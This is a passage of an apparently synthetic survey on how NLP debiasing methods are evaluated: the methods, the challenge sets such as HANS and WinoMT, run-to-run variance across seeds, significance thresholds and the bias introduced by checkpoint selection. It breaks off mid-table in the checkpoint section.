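# Comparing debiasing methods fairly across NLP tasks: single runs, checkpoint selection and the size of reported gains

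## Debiasing methods, the tasks they are tested on, and how a results table is made

Debiasing, or bias mitigation, means changing the data, training or outputs of a language model so that it relies less on a shortcut or treats groups of people more equally. A paper that proposes a debiasing method usually backs it with a results table that has a row for each method, a column for each test, and the best score in bold. The table seldom shows how many times the authors trained each model, how they picked the version they tested or what data guided the pick, though all three affect whether the method in bold is really the best.

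### Two meanings of bias

Dataset bias is a pattern in the training data that predicts the label without solving the task. The standard example comes from natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence implies another (entailment), contradicts it, or does neither (neutral). "The doctor was paid by the actor" does not imply "The doctor paid the actor", but a model that answers "entailment" whenever the words overlap will get this pair wrong. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) found that four models behaved this way, including BERT, Google's 2018 language model, on which many debiasing papers build. MNLI, the usual training set, is probably part of the cause, since they counted 2,158 examples in it that fit the overlap rule and only 261 that break it.

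Social bias is a difference in a model's behaviour or accuracy between groups of people. *Evaluating Gender Bias in Machine Translation* (Stanovsky, Smith and Zettlemoyer, 2019) tested translation systems on sentences such as "The doctor asked the nurse to help her in the operation". "Her" refers to the doctor, so a Spanish translation needs the feminine "la doctora". A system that translates every doctor as male writes "el doctor", which changes the meaning.

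In both cases the model relies on a correlation in its training data, but the same method does not suit both. A classifier can predict people's occupations without using their gender, but an inference model needs the words of the two sentences. For this reason, Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, rejected simply deleting the biased feature.

### The methods that recur in comparisons

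Every comparison needs a baseline, which is the same model trained to minimise average loss without debiasing. Most of the debiasing methods compared with it come from five families.

Reweighting changes how much each training example counts. *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models* (Schuster, Shah and colleagues, 2019) uses an optimiser to search for weights that reduce the correlation between giveaway phrases such as "did not" and the label they predict. Clark and colleagues use a simpler method. They first train a bias-only model, a classifier that is given only the shortcut, such as how many words the sentences share. If this model assigns probability b to the correct label, the example gets the weight 1 − b. Suppose the model assigns 0.9 to "entailment" and 0.05 to each of the other two labels for every overlapping pair. An overlapping pair whose correct label is "entailment" then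 gets a weight of 0.1, and one whose correct label is "neutral" gets 0.95.

Product of experts puts the bias-only model inside the training. For each label, the method multiplies the main model's probability p by the bias-only model's probability b, rescales the products so that they sum to one, and computes the loss on the result:

p̂ = softmax(log p + log b)

On the same two pairs, an untrained main model gives each label a probability of one third. For the true entailment, the product gives the correct label a probability of 0.9, so the loss is 0.11 instead of the 1.10 the main model would have alone, and the main model has little left to learn from that pair. For the neutral pair, the loss rises to 3.00, and the main model can lower it only by using something other than overlap. At test time, only the main model makes predictions.

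Both methods have known weaknesses. The derivation of product of experts assumes that the shortcut and the rest of the input are independent given the label. Clark and colleagues deliberately broke this assumption in synthetic data. On examples where the shortcut was unreliable, the main model learned to subtract the bias-only model's guess. It gave the label suggested by the shortcut an average probability of 22.5 percent, while an unbiased model would give it 33 percent. Their remedy, the learned mixin, lets the model set how much of b to use for each input. Reweighting failed on a different synthetic shortcut that only ruled out a label. The bias-only model gave the right answer a probability of about 50 percent on almost every example, so the weights were nearly equal.

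Later variants mostly change where b comes from or how it enters the loss. Karimi Mahabadi, Belinkov and Henderson (2019), in *End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora*, train the main and bias-only models together, and also try a "debiased focal loss" that squares 1 − b. Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020), in *Towards Debiasing NLU Models from Unknown Biases*, replace the hand-made bias-only model with a copy of the main model trained for a few passes over a small sample, reasoning that a model learns shortcuts first. Product of experts remains a common baseline. *Generalizing to Unseen Disaster Events* (2025), for example, includes it with a bias model that reads only words tied to a particular event.

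Adversarial training is more common in work on social bias. A second network, the discriminator, is trained to predict a protected attribute such as gender from the main model's internal representation. At the same time, the main model is trained to do its task and to make the discriminator's predictions fail. *Diverse Adversaries for Mitigating Bias in Training* (2021) compares training with one discriminator to training with several.

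In *Null It Out*, Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) object that such training is notoriously hard to get right and propose removing the concept from a finished representation instead. Their method, iterative nullspace projection (INLP), trains a linear classifier to predict gender from the model's vectors, then projects every vector onto the space where that classifier's output is zero. A new linear classifier can usually still predict gender from the projected vectors, so the procedure repeats until none can. For biographies encoded with BERT, they used 300 classifiers. Finally, they retrain only the last layer. INLP is guaranteed to remove only the gender information that a linear classifier can use. On word vectors, it cut a linear classifier's accuracy at telling male-biased from female-biased words from 100 percent to 49.3 percent, but a small nonlinear network still reached 85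 percent.

The fifth family balances the data before training by resampling until groups are the same size, either overall or within each label. This also works for shortcuts. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) splits the training examples by label and by whether a given shortcut is present, then retrains a model's last layer on equal numbers of examples from each combination.

Nearly all these methods have a trade-off hyperparameter that controls how strongly they debias. In INLP, it is the number of projections. Stronger debiasing usually lowers the task score. In their paper on *fairlib*, a software library with 14 debiasing methods, Shen, Li and colleagues (2022) point out that typically no method is best on both task score and fairness, which is why comparisons report both.

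### What the tasks measure

For dataset bias, the first number comes from in-distribution data, which is drawn in the same way as the training data and so has the same biases. The second comes from a challenge set, a test set built so that a known shortcut fails.

Researchers train models on MNLI, which has about 392,000 sentence pairs, and test them on HANS, a challenge set by McCoy and colleagues. They wrote 30 sentence templates for HANS and filled each 1,000 times. Word overlap leads to the right answer in only half the templates, so a model that always answers "entailment" scores 50 percent, which is the baseline for reading HANS results. The set is still in use. Ravuru and Srivastava, for example, test BERT and its successor RoBERTa on it.

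FEVER is a fact-checking dataset in which a model classifies a passage of evidence as supporting a claim, refuting it or being insufficient to judge it. Schuster and colleagues showed that BERT reaches 61.7 percent accuracy from the claim alone, where guessing gives 33.3. They built the FEVER-Symmetric set so that the claim alone doesn't predict the label. For example, they start with the claim "Tim Roth is an English actor" and its evidence, then add an invented pair in which both sentences call Roth American. Pairing each claim with the other's evidence gives two more pairs with the opposite label, so every claim appears once as supported and once as refuted. The set has 956 claim-evidence pairs, all built from examples that one leading system had answered correctly.

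Quora Question Pairs (QQP) tests whether a model can tell if two questions mean the same thing. Its challenge set, *PAWS* (Zhang, Baldridge and He, 2019), includes pairs that use the same words but differ in meaning, such as flights from New York to Florida and flights from Florida to New York. BERT scored above 90 percent on QQP but 33 percent on the Quora part of PAWS. A model that always answered "same" would score about as well, since 31.3 percent of the pairs are true paraphrases. Only 677 Quora pairs are available for evaluation. Utama and colleagues report results for duplicates and non-duplicates separately, because a method can gain on one and lose on the other.

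For social bias, a common task is to guess a person's occupation from a short biography. For *Bias in Bios*, De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019) collected 397,340 biographies in 28 occupations. The true positive rate for women surgeons is the share of them that the classifier labels as surgeons, and the true-positive-rate gap is that share minus the share for men. If the classifier correctly labels 60 percent of the women and 75 percent of the men, the gap is −15 points. Each occupation has its own gap, and Ravfogel and colleagues combine them by root mean square (square the gaps, average them, take the root), which gives the widest gaps the most weight. Some of these gaps are computed from few people. The rarest occupation, rapper, has 1,406 biographies, so a tenth set aside for validation holds about 140 rappers, men and women combined.

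Other work reports worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the group of examples where the model does worst. For the comment-moderation dataset CivilComments, Ravuru and Srivastava take the lowest accuracy among 16 groups, one for each combination of two labels and eight identities.

Translation systems are tested on two sets of sentences, one for translation quality and one for gender accuracy. Quality is measured with BLEU, which scores a translation by the word sequences it shares with a human reference. Gender accuracy is measured on WinoMT, a set of 3,888 English sentences like the one about the doctor, built by Stanovsky and colleagues. Software translates each sentence, finds the word for the doctor and identifies its grammatical gender. Gender accuracy is the percentage of sentences in which that gender is correct. The automatic method agreed with human annotators 87 percent of the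 time, close to the 90 percent agreement among the annotators. *Reducing Gender Bias in Neural Machine Translation as a Domain Adaptation Problem* (2020) notes that BLEU can't be computed on WinoMT because it has no reference translations. Researchers must compute BLEU on other text, so the two columns of a translation table describe different sentences.

### How a number gets into the table

One cell in the main table of Utama and colleagues shows a HANS accuracy of 69.7 for BERT after reweighting with their shallow model, under a schedule that gradually restores some of the down-weighted examples' weight.

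A reported score comes from one or more runs, each a complete training from start to final checkpoint. A seed fixes the random choices of a run: the initial weights, the data order and, here, the sample that trains the shallow model. Scores vary between runs that differ only in seed, sometimes by a lot on challenge sets, and the standard deviation over such runs is the run-to-run spread (σ). Authors choose how many runs to make, which ones to count and what to print. Utama and colleagues average five runs and print no spread in that table. Shen and colleagues print the mean and standard deviation of five runs for every method except INLP, which they ran once. In a separate check, Utama and colleagues trained ten shallow models, one of which never did better than guessing. They advise discarding such a model and drawing a new sample.

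Next, authors search for hyperparameters, choosing which settings to try and what data to evaluate them on. A method's tuning budget is the number of settings and runs it gets before its best run goes into the table. Utama and colleagues searched 20 combinations of sample size and training length for the shallow model, and evaluated them on training data alone. Because none of their datasets had validation data with a similar shift, Clark and colleagues tuned one variant of the learned mixin on the test set, which they disclosed. Choosing a model with data from the test distribution, which would not be available in real use, is called oracle selection. Readers can also miss a search when a table cell shows only its best result. In one table of *Applying Intrinsic Debiasing on Downstream Tasks* (2024), each debiased translation score is the best over several methods and places to apply them,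 while the baseline beside it had a single configuration.

A training run saves several copies of the model, called checkpoints, and one must be chosen to represent the run. The selection rule is the stated procedure for choosing a checkpoint or a hyperparameter setting. It normally relies on validation data, which are held-out examples used for these choices and not for reporting results. These examples are often in-distribution. Clark and colleagues avoided choosing a checkpoint by training without early stopping. In *fairlib*, the user can select the fairest checkpoint above a minimum accuracy, or the one closest to a perfect model, which would score 100 on both accuracy and fairness. A checkpoint with accuracy 72.30 and fairness 61.19 is √(27.70² + 38.81²) = 47.68 away from that perfect model.

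Authors choose which test examples to use and how to score them. MNLI models predict one of three labels and HANS has only two, so McCoy and colleagues counted both "neutral" and "contradiction" as "not entailment". WinoMT accuracy can cover all 3,888 sentences or, as in *Applying Intrinsic Debiasing on Downstream Tasks*, only the 1,584 that go against stereotype.

To compare their method with others, authors need scores for a baseline and for rival methods, which they can either produce or copy. Utama and colleagues trained their own baseline, which scored 61.5 on HANS, but copied the score of 69.2 for reweighting with a known bias from a paper by Clark and colleagues. The size of a gain depends on the baseline as much as on the rival method's score. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues reported 66.25 on FEVER-Symmetric for product of experts, a gain of 9.8 points over their own BERT baseline.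 Utama and colleagues copied that score but compared it with a BERT baseline of 63.1, which reduced the gain to 3.1 points.

The last step in making a results table is deciding which results count as best and putting them in bold. Utama and colleagues bold the largest challenge-set improvement within each family of methods, regardless of how performance on ordinary data changes. *Diverse Adversaries for Mitigating Bias in Training* bolds the best value in each column, so INLP's score for hiding the protected attribute in the representation is bold, although its accuracy is more than five points below that of the adversarial models. In its FEVER-Symmetric column, *Learning from others' mistakes* (2020) bolds the 59.95 from its own method but not the higher score of 66.25 copied from Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues.

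## How much results change when training is repeated

Ordinary training minimises average loss on the training data, and many models that behave differently elsewhere have about the same loss. A model that gets all 261 of the MNLI examples that break the word-overlap rule wrong loses less than 0.07 percentage points of training accuracy. A model that has learned the grammar therefore has little advantage in training loss over one that counts shared words, and chance factors such as the order of the examples can determine which of the two a run produces. Both models score about the same on in-distribution test data, which contains just as few of these examples, but their scores differ on HANS, where the rule fails half the time. Machine learning researchers call this underspecification.

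### One hundred runs of BERT

Google pretrained BERT on a large body of unlabelled text, and researchers then fine-tune it by training it further on a task such as MNLI. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned BERT 100 times. Every run started from the same pretrained weights and made three passes over the same data. The runs differed only in the order of the examples and the initial weights of the small classifier on top of BERT.

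On 9,815 MNLI examples that no run had trained on, the 100 models scored between 83.6 and 84.8 percent, and any two models gave the same label to 93.1 percent of the examples on average. Their scores varied much more on HANS. On one type of HANS example, which swaps subject and object, as in "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor", the worst model got none right and the best got 66 percent.

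The table gives percent accuracy over the 100 runs on HANS examples where the shortcut leads to the wrong answer. In "subsequence" examples, the second sentence is an unbroken stretch of the first, and in "constituent" examples, it is a complete clause of the first.

| HANS examples | Lowest | Highest | Mean | σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word overlap, all five types | 5 | 55 | 28 | 12 |
| Word overlap: subject and object swapped | 0 | 66 | 19 | 17 |
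| Word overlap: prepositional phrases | 4 | 76 | 41 | 18 |
| Word overlap: passives | 0 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Subsequence | 1 | 14 | 5 | 2 |
| Constituent | 3 | 24 | 13 | 4 |

The spread between runs varies by construction. All 100 models failed on passives, so the standard deviation there is tiny, and a small standard deviation can mean that every run learned the same wrong rule. The spread is widest on constructions that some runs handle fairly well and others hardly at all. If a debiased model scores ten points higher than the baseline on the word-overlap examples, with one run of each, the gain is less than one standard deviation, and a second run of the baseline could easily have matched it.

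Papers often report a single HANS score for the whole set, which hides most of this variation. The score averages six categories of equal size, and in three of them the shortcut gives the right answer and nearly every run scores above 90 percent. We can estimate the σ of the overall score from the table. It is about (12 + 2 + 4)/6 = 3 points if the three hard categories rise and fall together, and √(12² + 2² + 4²)/6, or about 2.1 points, if they vary independently.

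McCoy and colleagues think the loss surface has many local minima that training is equally likely to reach, so the one a given run reaches is close to arbitrary. They suggest using models with stronger inductive biases. They also suggest training on data that covers more constructions, so that fewer minima fail to account for them.

### Repeating the pretraining

Because all 100 runs shared one set of pretrained weights, McCoy and colleagues guessed that repeating the pretraining would make the models vary even more. In *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) pretrained BERT from scratch 25 times with different seeds. Each run took about four and a half days on 16 of Google's TPU chips. They then fine-tuned each model five times on MNLI.

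Accuracy on the HANS examples where the shortcut fails varied by nearly 20 points across pretraining seeds. Two fine-tuned models agreed on 88.3 percent of these examples if they shared a pretraining seed and on 81.9 percent if they did not. On MNLI the figures were 93.6 and 90.1 percent. The guess was right, at least for agreement between models. Different pretraining seeds reduced agreement on both datasets, and the reduction was again larger on the challenge set, HANS.

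They found the same pattern for social bias. Winogender is a set of 720 sentences about 60 occupations that tests how a system decides whom a pronoun refers to. Bias is measured by the correlation r between the system's gender leaning for each occupation and the occupation's actual gender balance in US labour statistics, so a lower r means less bias. Across the 25 pretraining seeds, accuracy was steady at 62.6 percent, give or take 1.2 points, while r ranged from 0.1 to 0.7. Depending on the seed, a researcher who tested only one of these models could have concluded that BERT has almost no occupational gender bias or a great deal of it.

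Part of that range comes from training the system that resolves the pronouns, which the researchers did five times per BERT model. To check how much, they trained 25 such systems on each of five pretrained models. Four of the five models gave fairly similar results. The fifth had an average r of 0.571, compared with 0.368 for one of the others (p = 0.009), so the pretraining seed alone had made a lasting difference.

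Sellam and colleagues also tried a debiasing method that continues the pretraining of each model for 50,000 steps on text with randomly swapped gendered pronouns. The debiased models had r between 0.0 and 0.4. This overlaps with the original range, so comparing one ordinary model with one debiased model could make the method look harmful. But each debiased model started from a particular ordinary model, so they could compare the two as a pair. Average r fell from 0.423 to 0.261 (p = 0.001), and most pairs improved. Pairing helps because the pretraining seed affects both models in a pair, and much of its effect cancels when one score is subtracted from the other.

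### Spread over runs and error from the test set

A score also depends on which examples happen to be in the test set. This sampling error would remain even if every run produced the same model. Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *A Tale of Two Variances*, separate the two parts with the law of total variance:

Var(score) = E[Var(score | model)] + Var(E[score | model])

The first term is evaluation noise, the variation that remains once the trained model is fixed. The second is the variation between trained models, and its square root is the run-to-run spread. Their experiments are on regression, not text, but the formula holds for any score.

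The sampling error of an accuracy score is easy to estimate. If a model gets a share p of n independent test items right, the standard deviation due to sampling is √(p(1 − p)/n). HANS has 5,000 word-overlap examples where the shortcut fails, and BERT's mean accuracy on them is 28 percent, which gives 0.6 points. This is somewhat too low, because HANS sentences come from templates and are not truly independent. The spread over runs is 12 points, about 19 times this estimate, so adding more sentences of the same kind would make the score almost no more reliable. On the 677 Quora pairs of PAWS, where BERT scored 33 percent, the sampling error is 1.8 points, and training with more seeds would not reduce it.

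The usual way to put an interval around a score is the bootstrap, which draws many new test sets at random from the existing one, with replacement, and measures how much the score varies. Since the trained model stays the same throughout, the interval covers error from the choice of test items but not variation between training runs. Sellam and colleagues propose the Multi-Bootstrap, which covers both. It starts from a grid of predictions with one row per test item and one column per seed.

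1. Draw as many columns as the grid has, at random and with replacement, so that some seeds appear twice and others not at all.
2. Draw rows in the same way.
3. Score each drawn seed on the drawn items and average over the seeds.
4. Repeat, in their experiments 1,000 times. The spread of these averages estimates the uncertainty from seeds and test items together.

The procedure compares two methods by computing the difference between them in every round. The p-value is the share of rounds in which the difference has the wrong sign. If one method modifies the other's models, the procedure uses the same drawn seeds for both. If the two sets of models were trained separately, it draws seeds for each set separately but still uses the same test items for both. If each pretraining seed has several fine-tuning runs, it first averages the results of those runs.

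In their own data, the choice of what to resample changes the conclusion. Pretraining 25 models on text with swapped pronouns from the start, instead of continuing the pretraining on it, lowered r from 0.256 to 0.192. Resampling only the seeds gives p = 0.005, a clearly significant benefit. Resampling only the 60 occupations gives p = 0.053, and resampling both gives p = 0.132, which is weak evidence for the method that needs more compute.

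### Fairness gaps in classifiers

Fairness gaps also vary between runs when a language model classifies text. In *Your fairness may vary*, Baldini, Wei and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned more than a dozen language models to detect toxic comments. Their fairness measure, equalized odds, compares comments that mention a sensitive topic such as religion with comments that don't. It is the larger of the gaps in true positive rate and false positive rate, so 0 is ideal. They found that model size explains little of the variation in fairness, and that fairness can vary even more than accuracy between runs with different random initializations. A single run is therefore a less reliable estimate of a model's fairness than of its accuracy.

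Ganesh, Chang and colleagues (2023), in *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness*, investigated why fairness varies between runs. They used census records and face images, not text, and a small network with one hidden layer. In one set of 50 runs they varied only the initial weights, and in another only the order of the training data. Varying the order alone produced as much variation in fairness as varying both. With the order fixed, most of the variation disappeared, and fairness rose and fell almost together across runs with different initial weights (average correlation 0.94).

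Ganesh and colleagues trace the effect to groups with few training examples, where the model's predictions are less certain and change more easily. The most recent training updates have the most influence, so fairness fluctuates from one pass over the data to the next even after overall performance has settled. They therefore propose measuring the variation between passes of a single run, which takes less compute than training many times. They measured it over the last 200 passes of 300-pass runs, but a BERT run of three passes is too short for this.

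Fixing the seed often doesn't make a result repeatable, because graphics processors do many additions in parallel, and rounding makes the sum depend slightly on the order in which they finish. In *Are My Deep Learning Systems Fair?*, Qian, Pham and colleagues (2021) trained image classifiers 16 times each with the same seed, data and settings, using 22 debiasing techniques and five baselines. For one technique, the gap between groups in the share of positive predictions ranged from 27.3 to 39.9 percent across runs, a difference of 12.6 points. The size of this variation depended greatly on the task, and for a classifier of everyday photographs the same measure changed by less than 0.1 points.

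Qian and colleagues also show that relying on a single run can reverse the conclusion about a method. One method they tested was gradient reversal, a form of adversarial training. Over 16 runs, it worsened bias amplification, the degree to which a model exaggerates a correlation in its training data, from an average of 7.4 percent for the baseline to 8.7 percent. But one gradient reversal run scored 6.1 percent and one baseline run scored 7.8 percent, so comparing only those two would have suggested that the method worked. In 14 of 154 comparisons, a technique that was worse on average had at least one run that beat a run of the baseline. Bias also varied significantly more between runs with gradient reversal than with the baseline, so a baseline's σ may understate the variation of the method compared with it. Qian and colleagues surveyed 32 papers on fairness in deep learning from 2016 to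 2020 and found that 34.4 percent used more than one training run.

### A speech recognition study with six seeds

Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, compare the effect of the seed with that of a design choice. Their study concerns speech recognition, so its numbers do not apply to text, but it separates the possible causes more thoroughly than the text studies do. They fine-tuned Granite-Speech-2B, a system that turns speech into tokens and passes them to a language model. The design choice was the compression factor, which sets how much audio goes into each token. They tried five factors, from 168 tokens per ten seconds of speech down to 63.

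They did 14 training runs, using six seeds for the system's standard factor, three for each of two other factors and one for each of the remaining two. Each run made one pass over 460 hours of LibriSpeech audiobook recordings. All runs started from the same weights, so the seed could affect only the order of the data and dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training.

The main fairness measure is the normalized gap, which is the word error rate of the worst-served group minus that of the best-served group, divided by the overall rate. With group error rates of 12 and 6 percent and an overall rate of 8 percent, the gap is 0.75. The gap between ethnic groups in the Fair-Speech test set was chosen as the primary result before any results were seen, on condition that it passed a preset robustness test.

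Across the nine runs that combine three compression factors with three seeds, the seed accounted for 85.3 percent of the variation in the ethnicity gap and compression for 8.3 percent (p = 0.009 for the seed). But compression accounted for most of the variation in the gender and age gaps, at 87.5 and 90.8 percent. The spread over seeds was larger than the spread over compression factors in 23 of the 30 combinations of group type and fairness measure.

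None of the six runs at the standard factor had gone wrong in any way that ordinary testing would reveal. On held-out LibriSpeech recordings their word error rates lay within 0.04 points of one another. On Common Voice, a test set from outside the training collection, they spanned 8.57 points, and the seed with the lowest LibriSpeech error had the highest error there. (Whether validation scores can identify good runs of debiased text models is a question for the next section.)

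The study also shows that the interval a careful single-run paper would report understates the variation between training runs. Black speakers had the highest error rate at every compression factor. Across the six seeds, their error rate spanned 4.68 points, 2.7 times the width of the 95 percent bootstrap interval for a single run (1.76 points). More test data doesn't remove this variation. When Ginjala and colleagues enlarged their set of accented speech from 2,333 to 8,998 recordings, the bootstrap interval for the ratio between the worst and best group became nine times narrower, but the standard deviation over seeds only fell from 1.27 to 1.22.

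The accent ratio varies over seeds largely because overall accuracy does, but this is much less true of the ethnicity gap. The accent ratio has a correlation of 0.94 with the overall error rate, and only 4 percent of its variance over seeds remains after adjusting for that rate, compared with 81 percent for the ethnicity gap. Dropout is not the main cause of the variation in the ethnicity gap either, because 78 percent of the spread remained with dropout switched off. This is consistent with the finding by Ganesh and colleagues that data order matters most, though small differences in the order of computation could also have contributed.

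The result depends on the amount and variety of training data. With 960 hours, including more difficult recordings, the seed had a larger effect than compression in only 6 of the 30 combinations, and the two effects were almost equal for the ethnicity gap. Quantity alone doesn't explain the change, because the spread grew by 37 percent when training data increased from 100 to 460 hours of similar recordings. Training for three passes instead of one increased the spread by another 20 percent.

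### How far apart two single runs must be

If σ is known, it takes two steps to find out how large a difference between two single runs has to be before it means anything. Suppose two methods are in truth equally good, and each score is the same true value plus independent noise with standard deviation σ. Variances of independent quantities add, so the difference between the scores has variance σ² + σ² = 2σ² and standard deviation √2σ. If the noise is roughly normal, 95 percent of such differences lie within 1.96 standard deviations of zero, and the threshold is

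1.96 × √2 × σ ≈ 2.77σ

If σ is 2.6 points, within the range of 2.1 to 3 worked out above for overall HANS accuracy, the threshold is 2.77 × 2.6 = 7.2 points. Two runs of the same method would differ by 2.9 points on average, and one pair in twenty would differ by more than 7.2. A five-point lead for one run of a debiasing method over one run of the baseline is therefore not enough to show that the method works.

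Ginjala and colleagues apply this rule to their own measurements. The table below also gives the number of seeds per system needed to detect a true difference of 0.5 or 1.0 with 80 percent probability, using the formula in the section on a protocol for comparisons. The worst-to-best ratio is the highest group error rate divided by the lowest.

| Groups | Measure | σ | Smallest meaningful difference between single runs | Seeds to detect 0.5 | Seeds to detect 1.0 |
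|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethnicity | Normalized gap | 0.108 | 0.30 | 1 | 1 |
| Ethnicity | Worst-to-best ratio | 0.278 | 0.77 | 5 | 2 |
| Accent | Worst-to-best ratio | 1.219 | 3.38 | 94 | 24 |
| Gender | Worst-to-best ratio | 0.193 | 0.53 | 3 | 1 |

The first row lists one seed for the ethnicity gap because a difference of 0.5 is more than four times σ there. Few methods change a gap by that much, so the entry does not show that one run is generally enough. Ginjala and colleagues warn that all these numbers are accurate only to an order of magnitude, because they rest on six runs. If the noise is normally distributed, the true σ could plausibly be about 0.6 to 2.5 times an estimate from six runs. The ethnicity gap's threshold of 0.30 could therefore be 0.2 or 0.7.

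The rule has other limits. If the two methods have different spreads, as gradient reversal and its baseline did, the threshold is 1.96 × √(σ₁² + σ₂²). If the runs form pairs that share random variation, like the MultiBERTs models before and after debiasing, the difference varies less and a smaller gap can be meaningful. The normal approximation is poor for scores close to zero. On subject-object swaps, for example, the mean is 19 percent and σ is 17 points, so the noise cannot be symmetric. The formula gives a threshold of 47 points there, which is best read as a sign that one run provides almost no information about performance on this type of example.

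### Larger language models and random decoding

Work from 2025 and 2026 repeats these measurements on newer and larger models, with mixed results. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (2026) provides the closest parallel to HANS. It compares language models pretrained with different seeds, using CrowS-Pairs, a test of whether a model prefers stereotyped sentences. As with HANS, the overall score varied much less across seeds (3.94 points) than the score for one category, stereotypes about physical appearance (19.44 points).

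Fine-tuning studies also find variation between runs, though it is often smaller. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) fine-tuned OLMo-7B and T5-11B with three seeds each and tested them for 32 cognitive biases, most of which are errors of judgment, such as the framing effect, rather than social biases. The bias scores varied slightly more across seeds than scores on MMLU, a knowledge test. For some biases, one seed gave a score near zero and another a much higher one. Averaging over the three seeds recovered much of the pattern of biases in the original fully fine-tuned models, with correlations of 0.49 for OLMo and 0.59 for T5.

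Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025), in *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds*, measured task accuracy, not bias, for RoBERTa-large with five seeds. The standard deviation was 0.07 points on Quora Question Pairs but 12.83 on COPA, a small test of causal reasoning. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, accuracy had a standard deviation of only 0.24 points, yet two runs gave different answers to about 5 percent of the questions. If those questions concern one group of people more than another, a fairness gap can change while accuracy barely changes.

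Some effects are so large that the seed hardly matters. *Reference-Based Bias Detection in LLMs via Relative Representations of Hidden States* (2026) fine-tuned a Llama model on two datasets, with three seeds for each, and measured how far its internal representations of social groups shifted. The average shifts for the two datasets differed by 0.38, and the standard deviations across seeds were 0.013 and 0.024. By the formula for unequal spreads, even two single runs would need to differ by only about 0.05 for the gap to be larger than seed variation would likely explain.

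Prompted models add a source of variation that classifiers don't have. A chat model usually picks each word at random according to its probabilities, so it can answer the same question differently each time. A decoding seed fixes these random choices. *Robust Bias Evaluation with FilBBQ* (2026), a test of bias in Filipino, scores each model over several decoding seeds and reports the averages. On a prompt about the interests of gay people, one model's bias score averaged 0.07, but two of its runs scored −1.00. The developers criticise earlier versions of the test in other languages for scoring a single answer to each question.

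Changing the decoding seed can affect results more when a study divides them more finely. In *Can RAG-Based QA Stay Neutral?*, Lai, Zou and colleagues (2026) gave models news articles from the left, centre and right and measured how many slanted facts appeared in their answers. When they regenerated the answers to 100 questions with new decoding seeds, the overall share of slanted facts had a standard deviation of at most 0.5 points, but the share of one side's slanted facts that the models repeated had a standard deviation of up to 7 points. For two of the three models tested this way, whether the model repeated more of the right's slanted facts than the centre's depended on the seed.

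The test items can be random too. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) uses a language model to write the variations that test other models for bias in hiring decisions. When the model wrote new variations with three seeds, the estimated effects had an average standard deviation of 0.64 points. This variation matters because the effects are also small. For example, the estimated advantage for applicants with better Spanish was 2.6, 1.4 and 0.7 points with the three seeds.

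The spread over decoding seeds can also be negligible. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) reports the ratio between outcomes for Black and white users of two open models. Over three seeds, the ratio averaged close to 1 for both models, with a standard deviation of 0.002 for one and 0.015 for the other. OpenAI's interface offered no seed setting for GPT-5.2, so the researchers sent each of a sample of prompts five times, about 18,000 calls in total. Repeated calls measure only the randomness in a model's answers. Measuring how much its bias would change with another training run requires training the model again, which only the developer can do for a closed model.

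## Choosing the checkpoint by validation accuracy or BLEU

When a training run saves several checkpoints, researchers must choose one to report. They usually score each checkpoint on in-distribution validation data, using a metric such as accuracy for a classifier or BLEU for a translation system, and keep the one with the highest score. Zhou, Nie and colleagues (2020), in *The Curse of Performance Instability in Analysis Datasets*, describe this as the standard routine in studies that test inference models on challenge sets.

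Choosing the checkpoint with the highest validation accuracy or BLEU can favor a model that relies on the shortcut, because the validation data carry the same bias as the training data. The highest of several validation scores also usually overestimates that checkpoint's performance, because each score contains some random error. Adding more validation data of the same kind reduces the random error but not the bias.

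### Validation data with the same shortcut

The image dataset Colored MNIST makes the effect of the bias easy to calculate. It contains handwritten digits in two classes, coloured red or green. The colour matches the class label 90 percent of the time in one training set, 80 percent in another, and only 10 percent in the test set. A quarter of the labels are deliberately wrong, so a model that uses only the shape of the digit can score at most 75 percent.

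Suppose the validation data come equally from the two training collections. A checkpoint that uses only colour then scores 85 percent on validation, and one that uses only shape scores 75. Choosing by validation accuracy keeps the colour checkpoint, which scores 10 percent on the test collection, while the shape checkpoint would still score 75 there. Li, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization*, tracked validation and test accuracy during training for three methods on this kind of problem, and found that checkpoints with high validation accuracy often had low test accuracy. They attribute this to the shortcut in the validation data, and propose rebalancing those data so that the shortcut no longer predicts the label.

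Word overlap in MNLI is a milder case because few examples involve it. A checkpoint that correctly classifies every exception to the overlap rule gains less than 0.07 points of validation accuracy, which is too small to detect given the score's sampling error of about 0.37 points.

A less biased checkpoint can even score lower. For example, one checkpoint might always follow the overlap rule, while a second gets every exception right but misjudges 15 percent of the examples that fit the rule. On the training set, the second would get all 261 exceptions right but 324 of the 2,158 examples that fit the rule wrong, so it would do slightly worse than the first on data of this kind. If both behaved the same way on HANS, the second would score 92.5 percent and the first 50 percent.

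Zhou and colleagues measured how closely validation scores track challenge-set scores during training. For each seed, they computed the Spearman correlation between the checkpoints' accuracies on two datasets, then averaged over seeds. The correlation is 1 if both datasets rank the checkpoints in the same order and 0 if the rankings are unrelated. It was above 0.95 between MNLI and SNLI, another ordinary inference dataset, but low between these and the challenge sets, especially two sets of "stress tests", one about numbers and one about word overlap. Most scores rise early in training, which by itself should make the rankings agree, so the low correlations are strong evidence that scores on different datasets change differently later in training. Accuracy on the number test could change sharply from one checkpoint to the next while MNLI accuracy stayed almost flat.

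To measure how much this lowers accuracy, they split each challenge set, chose checkpoints on 80 percent of it, and tested them on the other 20 percent. They compared these with checkpoints chosen on MNLI validation data. The table gives BERT's mean accuracy in percent.

| Challenge set | Checkpoint chosen on MNLI | Checkpoint chosen on the same challenge set |
|---|---|---|
| HANS | 61.6 | 64.3 |
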